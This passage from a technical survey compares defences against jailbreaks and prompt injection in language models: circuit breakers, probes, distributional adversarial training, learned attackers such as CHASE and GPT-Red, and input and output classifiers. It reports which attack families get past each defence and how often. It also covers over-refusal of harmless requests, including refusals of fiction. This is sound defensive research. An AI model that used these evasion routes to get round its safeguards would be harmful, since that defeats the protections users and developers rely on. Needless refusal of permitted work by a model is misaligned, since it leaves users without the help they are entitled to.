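Wertheizer and colleagues' own method, AnchorRep, does include such a target. It makes the model's representations of harmful prompts less similar to those of a second, frozen model, pulls them towards a refusal direction, and penalises changes on harmless prompts. None of the five models they trained produced gibberish on the same test. They did find another failure, in which the model answers a harmful request fluently but makes up the content, such as a device that doesn't exist. That output is harmless but incorrect, and a user might not notice the error.

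A second re-evaluation raises doubts about the attack module. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, tested the public Llama models and averaged the verdicts of three judges:

| Model | Plain harmful requests | Word-level attack | Rewriting by another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 3.8% | 27.7% | 55.1% |
| Triplet | 0% | 0.4% | 39.8% |
| Triplet with attack module | 25.6% | 22.2% | 43.6% |

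The version with the attack module did worse on plain harmful requests than the undefended model, possibly because it starts to comply before its output breaks down, which some judges count as harmful. That may not fully explain the result, since Simko and colleagues had measured a 0% success rate for the same type of word-level attack with both of their judges. On this evidence, the simpler triplet version is the safer choice against attackers who can only send text, although neither version protects much against rewritten requests.

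### Detecting harmful representations instead of changing them

A probe avoids broken text. Zou and colleagues trained one on the same harmful and harmless data to check the hidden representation of each token as the model generates text. If the probe flags any token, the system stops the answer and shows a refusal message. The researchers set the probe's threshold to stop about as many ordinary requests as circuit breakers did.

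| Model | Undefended | Probe | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 32.6% | 6.8% | 3.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 80.6% | 14.3% | 11.2% |

These attack success rates are averages over five test settings. The probe did nearly as well as circuit breakers without changing the model, and it gives the user a clear message. But the probe's test was easier, because the attackers didn't know about the probe and didn't try to evade it.

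The two methods can also work together. Circuit breakers change the hidden representations so sharply that a monitor could detect when they activate, stop the answer and show the reason.

### Dependence on labels and model size

These methods all learn what counts as harmful from the labels on their training texts. When Zou and colleagues trained circuit breakers on one category of harm at a time, protection against the other categories depended largely on how similar they were to the training category. Training on broad categories such as illegal activities generalized better than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime.

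The harmless examples matter as much as the harmful ones. If the harmless examples are all everyday conversations and the harmful ones are all about dangerous subjects, a model can reduce the loss by separating the subjects rather than harmful answers from harmless ones. This may be one reason a model produces gibberish in response to harmless requests that sound risky. A trainer should therefore include harmless questions about dangerous subjects and check the answers for gibberish as well as refusals.

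The changes are also reversible. Yousefpour and colleagues found that fine-tuning their model on unsafe data brought the harmful answers back.

Most of the evidence comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the largest models tested had 14 billion. Training Llama 3 8B with the triplet method and the attack module took up to 12 hours on one H200 GPU, and Simko and colleagues warn that the method may therefore be hard to apply to models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

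## Checking robustness against attacks not used in training

Adversarial training and the methods that change hidden representations both learn from a limited set of harmful texts, and an attacker can write something that resembles none of them. Hu and colleagues attribute the resulting failures to two errors, which need separate remedies.

### Two ways to miss an attack

One error comes from the search for damaging changes. If the search stops too early, the model never trains against the worst case near a training request. A longer or better search reduces this error.

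The other error is in the choice of requests. A search that stays close to one phrasing misses most other ways of phrasing the same request, so a model that withstands carefully optimised attacks can still answer a request it should refuse when that request is translated or put in the past tense.

Hu and colleagues express the second error as a gap between two averages. The trainer wants a low value of the population robust risk,

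R_pop(θ) = E_(x,y)∼q [ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where q is the distribution of harmful answers in natural language and of the prompts that lead to them. The training code minimises the same average over a fixed dataset. Suppose 80% of harmful requests are commands and 20% are questions in the past tense, but the dataset contains only commands. If training brings the loss down to 0.1 on commands and leaves it at 3 on past-tense questions, the training average is 0.1 and the true average is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.68. A better search for δ would not reveal the difference.

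Attacks also differ in how many models they work on. A string of odd tokens found with one model's gradients often works only on that model. A natural prompt that tends to precede a harmful answer should work on many, because those models were trained on much the same text. Hu and colleagues want training to cover these natural prompts.

### Distributional adversarial training

An ordinary generator estimates how likely an answer is given a prompt. Covering more phrasings requires a model that works in reverse and generates prompts for a given answer. A diffusion language model can do this because it learns the joint distribution of prompts and answers and can fill in a missing part of a text.

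Hu and colleagues' method, distributional adversarial training, works as follows:

1. They take harmful answers from the training part of HarmBench.
2. The diffusion model LLaDA-8B writes 1,000 different prompts for each answer.
3. They try every prompt on the generator they want to protect, rate the harm in its reply with StrongREJECT, and keep the 16 most effective prompts for each answer. This gives 1,600 prompts.
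4. They apply continuous adversarial training to these prompts.

Hu and colleagues kept Xhonneux and colleagues' contrast between the refusal and the harmful answer but dropped its thresholds. They replaced the next-token loss on ordinary requests with a KL penalty and set the radius so high that only the number of search steps limits the adversary. They made the same changes to the ordinary continuous training they used for comparison.

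The diffusion prompts were varied, with an average cosine similarity of 0.178 between pairs, lower than for either of the other two attacks measured.

### What the bound guarantees

Hu and colleagues prove that prompts from the diffusion model can replace natural prompts in training if the two distributions are similar enough. They measure the difference with total variation, which is the largest gap between a set of prompts' probability under one distribution and its probability under the other.

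Suppose that, for a certain harmful answer, natural prompts are 50% commands, 30% questions and 20% past-tense requests, while the diffusion model's prompts are 60%, 30% and 10%. If prompts within each type are distributed identically, the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.1. If the loss always lies between −M and M, the average losses under the two distributions differ by at most 2M times this distance, which is 1 when M = 5.

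The proof applies this inequality to each harmful answer and then averages over the answers. If the average total variation is at most ε, then

|R_pop − R_diff| ≤ 2Mε

where R_diff is the robust risk on the diffusion model's prompts.

The bound is useful only if ε is small, as the fidelity assumption requires, but Hu and colleagues do not measure ε. At ε = 1 the bound is 2M, which is uninformative because it holds for any two distributions. Their experiments also differ from the setting of the theorem. They keep only the 16 most effective of 1,000 prompts, which changes the distribution and again leaves a finite sample. The training loss also has no fixed limit M, although clipping would give it one.

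A more basic limitation is that the theorem bounds only the average loss, while attackers don't draw their prompts at random. A phrasing that makes up one in a thousand natural prompts adds almost nothing to that average, but an attacker who discovers that it works can use it every time. The theorem is a reason to train on more varied prompts, but it doesn't guarantee robustness against a determined attacker.

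### Comparing the methods by request

Hu and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set, using five attacks. An attack succeeded if any of its attempts got a harmful answer. The last column counts the requests that at least one attack broke:

| Training | Word-level search | Rewriting by a model | Random changes | Plain request, repeated | Diffusion prompts | At least one |
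|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% |
| Continuous | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Latent | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% |
| MixAT with word-level examples | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion prompts, no perturbation | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% |
| Distributional | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% |

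On Qwen2.5-14B, the share of requests broken by at least one attack was 100% without a defence, 93% after continuous training, 75% after MixAT and 18% after distributional training.

An average over attacks can understate how often at least one attack succeeds. Circuit breakers had an average attack success rate of 35%, but they resisted all five attacks on only 6 of the 100 requests.

The new method's lead needs a caveat, because the strongest test attack resembles its training data. The same diffusion technique produced both, though for different requests. Without that attack, the table leaves no lead over MixAT. The other four attacks together broke at most 10% of requests after MixAT and between 8% and 18% after distributional training. On Qwen2.5-14B, the corresponding limits are 7% for MixAT and 8% for the new method. (There the new method also trained with 40 search steps, while continuous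 training had 20.)

Diffusion prompts are arguably a fair test of robustness to natural-language attacks. Hu and colleagues found that those that worked on Llama 3 8B also worked on five other models far more often than prompts from the other attacks they tried, which suggests that the diffusion prompts exploit a weakness the models share. But the five attacks don't include past-tense or translated requests, the two failures that motivated the work. The attacks also had unequal budgets, with 1,024 prompts per request for the diffusion attack and 20 rounds for the rewriting attack.

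The last column gives an upper bound on robustness, not a lower bound as Hu and colleagues describe it. Distributional training protected 64 of the 100 requests against these five attacks, and adding a sixth attack could not raise that number. As long as the judge labels the answers correctly, testing with any finite set of attacks can overstate a model's worst-case robustness but never understate it.

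### Which parts of the method matter

The method needs both diffusion prompts and perturbed embeddings. Training on diffusion prompts without perturbing their embeddings protected well against other diffusion prompts, but attacks using random changes still succeeded on 88% of requests. Continuous training alone, which perturbs the embeddings, handled random changes better but left the model vulnerable to diffusion prompts.

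When Hu and colleagues raised the number of prompts per harmful answer from 1 to 16, the success rate of the diffusion attack fell from 54% to 22%. In the main comparison, the attack succeeded 32% of the time with 16 prompts, but the models there answered slightly more harmless requests, which may explain the difference.

The effectiveness of the prompts mattered more than their number. Training on the 16 least effective of 1,000 prompts left 61% of requests vulnerable to the diffusion attack, a worse result than training on a single effective prompt produced.

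### The cost in harmless requests

XSTest measures over-refusal with 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about "killing" a computer program. Hu and colleagues report the share that each model answered:

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.660 | 0.748 |
| Continuous | 0.464 | 0.544 |
| Latent | 0.444 | – |
| Circuit breakers | 0.672 | – |
| MixAT with word-level examples | 0.456 | 0.388 |
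| Diffusion prompts, no perturbation | 0.536 | – |
| Distributional | 0.464 | 0.464 |

After distributional training, both models refused more than half of these requests. On Llama, ordinary continuous training led to exactly the same refusal rate, so the diffusion prompts do not seem to be the cause. The figure for circuit breakers is not comparable, because that model's training data included XSTest and some of its answers may be gibberish.

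Scores on general knowledge barely moved on Llama. On Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy on an easy set of science questions fell from 86.2% to 81.6%.

A trainer can accept less robustness in exchange for fewer refusals. Hu and colleagues varied the weight of the KL penalty and the number of search steps, and found that distributional training was more robust than continuous training and MixAT at every level of compliance. When they tuned the distributionally trained model to answer almost as many harmless requests as the original model, it was still about as robust as the older methods. This comparison used only the diffusion attack, so it has the same bias as the main result.

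### CHASE: training against a learned attacker

A trainer can also get varied prompts by training a second model to attack. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gave a 14-billion-parameter model harmful requests to rewrite, without showing it any known jailbreaks. The model's reward was the product of two scores between 0 and 1, one for how specific and convincing the harmful answer was and one for how well it served the original request. A rewrite that drifted to another subject and scored 0.9 and 0.1 received 0.09, while one that scored 0.6 on both received 0.36. Adding the scores would have given them similar rewards, 1.0 and 1.2.

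The defender, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at first complied with every rewrite that Markasserithodi and colleagues collected for its training. They first trained it by reinforcement learning with GRPO, which raised the share of refusals to 48%. The model could learn little from GRPO when nearly all its answers to a prompt were alike, so they then sampled many answers from the partly trained model, kept the best refusals, and fine-tuned the model on these and on helpful answers to harmless requests.

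They repeated the same training with prompts from a single known attack family, PAIR, in which a model revises its prompt after each refusal. The table gives average StrongREJECT scores over two sets of 100 requests, where lower is better:

| Test attack | No extra training | Trained on PAIR | Trained on the learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Branching search over rewrites | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
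| Evolutionary search | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Persuasion | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Translation | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

The overall averages understate the difference because one of the models was trained on PAIR. On the other four families, training on PAIR lowered the average score by 9%, while training on the learned attacker lowered it by 51%. Testing only on PAIR would have favored the PAIR-trained model, even though it was less robust to the other attacks.

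Neither kind of training helped against translated requests. On JailbreakBench, the scores for these requests rose from 0.040 to 0.124 and 0.115. The scores are still low, but the model refused fewer translated requests than before (77% instead of 92% after training with the learned attacker). The protection from the rewrites used in training apparently did not extend to other languages.

The results on PAIR also show how much adaptation matters. JailbreakBench's saved PAIR prompts, which were written against another model, had a 0% success rate against the CHASE defender. When PAIR could respond to the defender's own refusals, the defender refused only 11% of requests. The two tests used different judges, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. By 2025, many published defences had failed once attackers adapted to them, and Markasserithodi and colleagues cite this weakness as a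 motive for their work.

Two more cycles of attack and defence lowered the average score to 0.16 and then 0.12. Over the same cycles, the learned attacker's raw success rate rose from 51% to 76% because more of its attempts got some kind of answer. But the answers became less specific and convincing. A tester who counted only non-refusals would have concluded that the defence was getting worse.

Over-refusal depended heavily on the test. After one cycle, the defender refused none of 100 ordinary instructions but 55.6% of XSTest prompts. Its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of chat answers, dropped from 7.42 to 5.50. On XSTest, it answered 96% of the questions about the privacy of public figures but only 8% of those set in games or fiction. Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that the refusals of fiction are justified because most jailbreaks in circulation use role-play. Those refusals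 may be acceptable in a banking assistant, but they would make the model of little use to a novelist.

### What developers reported in 2026

OpenAI also trains its production models against a learned attacker, on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker trained on prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a web page, email or other material to divert an AI agent from its user's task. A valid output here is one that sticks to the task. Several defender models trained alongside the attacker and earned rewards for both resisting the attack and finishing the original task, so they had no incentive to refuse everything.

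In scenarios GPT-Red had not trained on, it broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, while human testers succeeded in 13%. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model trained on GPT-Red's attacks, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI also tested general abilities and over-refusal, and reports no loss.

The 0.05% comes from the same attacker that supplied the training data, so results from other attackers are more informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a benchmark of 1,810 injections from the security company Gray Swan. The estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts per scenario was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra resisted 99.79% of OpenAI's own indirect injections. At that 0.21% failure rate, the chance of at least one success in 15 independent attempts would be about 3%, so repetition explains only part of the difference between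 0.21% and 8.5%.

OpenAI took half of its fixed jailbreak test prompts from an attacker not used in training. In another test, attackers adjusted their approach over several turns, and the model succeeded only if it withstood all n attempts. Astra did better than earlier models on both tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such comparisons can favor a new model. OpenAI notes that its fixed prompts were designed to break earlier models, so those models' low scores are expected.

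OpenAI reports that Astra is also less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests. But the company warned before the release that the additional safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity.

Anthropic's 2026 cards show why over-refusal rates and harmful-response rates should be read together. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model and still responded harmlessly to most single harmful requests. Claude Mythos 5.1 also rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, and would have looked like a clear success on that result alone, but Anthropic found that it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

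### Separate classifiers as a second layer

Developers also defend generators with separately trained classifiers that detect invalid outputs and block harmful exchanges. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a pair, one that checks the user's input and one that checks the output as it is generated. Both are trained on synthetic texts based on a written list of harmful and permitted kinds of content, so the developer can change the list and generate new data when a new threat appears. Large collections of harmless inputs and outputs help reduce false alarms.

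A response such as "Yes, the second one" can be harmless or dangerous depending on the question, so *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) uses an exchange classifier, which reads each response together with the conversation. It also reduces compute with a cascade, in which lightweight classifiers check every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a more compute-intensive classifier. For example, if the first check used 1% as much compute as the second and passed on 1.5% of the traffic, the total would be 2.5%, or one fortieth, of the compute needed to run the second on everything. The paper reports the same reduction for its whole system. Linear probes on the generator's hidden representations also contribute to the verdict. OpenAI added similar activation classifiers with GPT-5.6.

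The system refused 0.05% of production traffic, and some of those refusals were presumably correct. This rate is not comparable to the much higher refusal rates of adversarially trained models on XSTest, because production traffic contains few requests that sound dangerous.

In over 1,700 hours of attempts, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. This is good evidence against the existence of a universal jailbreak, an attack that works for any question. It is weaker evidence that the defense protects each single question, because an attack that got full answers to seven of the eight would not count as a success.

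Classifiers can be stricter on particular subjects. Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers redirect flagged requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, and Anthropic judged these safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* cites early Anthropic data in which more than 95% of sessions had no such fallback, but adds that the filters appear quite sensitive and can frustrate users.

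Unlike adversarial training, a separate classifier cannot make the generator worse at mathematics, and the developer can update it without retraining the generator. But it protects only people who use the developer's service, since anyone running a downloaded model can leave the classifier out.

A strong classifier can also hide weaknesses in the generator. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of the model that rarely refused requests on one biosecurity benchmark when the classifiers were off. Every version with the full production safeguards refused them. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

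### A test plan

1. Hold out whole attack families. New prompts from a familiar method are an easy test, as the model trained on PAIR shows. Include at least one family in another language, and use requests that appear nowhere in the training data.
2. Let testers adapt. Give them the finished defence, its refusals and time to revise their approach, and state how much effort they spent. OpenAI devoted over 700,000 GPU hours to an automated search for universal jailbreaks before releasing GPT-5.6. A defence that survives an afternoon of testing has shown much less.
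3. Sample repeatedly. An attack that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 200 independent attempts with a probability of 87%. An article in VentureBeat notes that Anthropic reported results from campaigns of 200 attempts for Claude Opus 4.5. Even a plain request can eventually work. Hu and colleagues got a harmful answer to 33% of unaltered requests by asking the undefended Llama model 1,000 times.
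4. Check the judge. If it wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless answers as harmful, 1,000 independent samples produce at least one false success with a probability of 63%. Have people read the answers behind the reported successes.
5. Test the generator and the classifiers separately, then together.
6. Include harmless look-alike requests, among them fiction, history and defensive security work. Measure the undefended model on the same requests. Compare defences at settings where they answer about the same share.
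7. Report by request as well as by attack. Average success rates of 20% for each of five attacks could mean that 20% of requests are vulnerable, or all of them. A grid with a row for each request and a column for each attack settles this and shows which requests keep failing. State the number of requests too. With no successes in 100, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.
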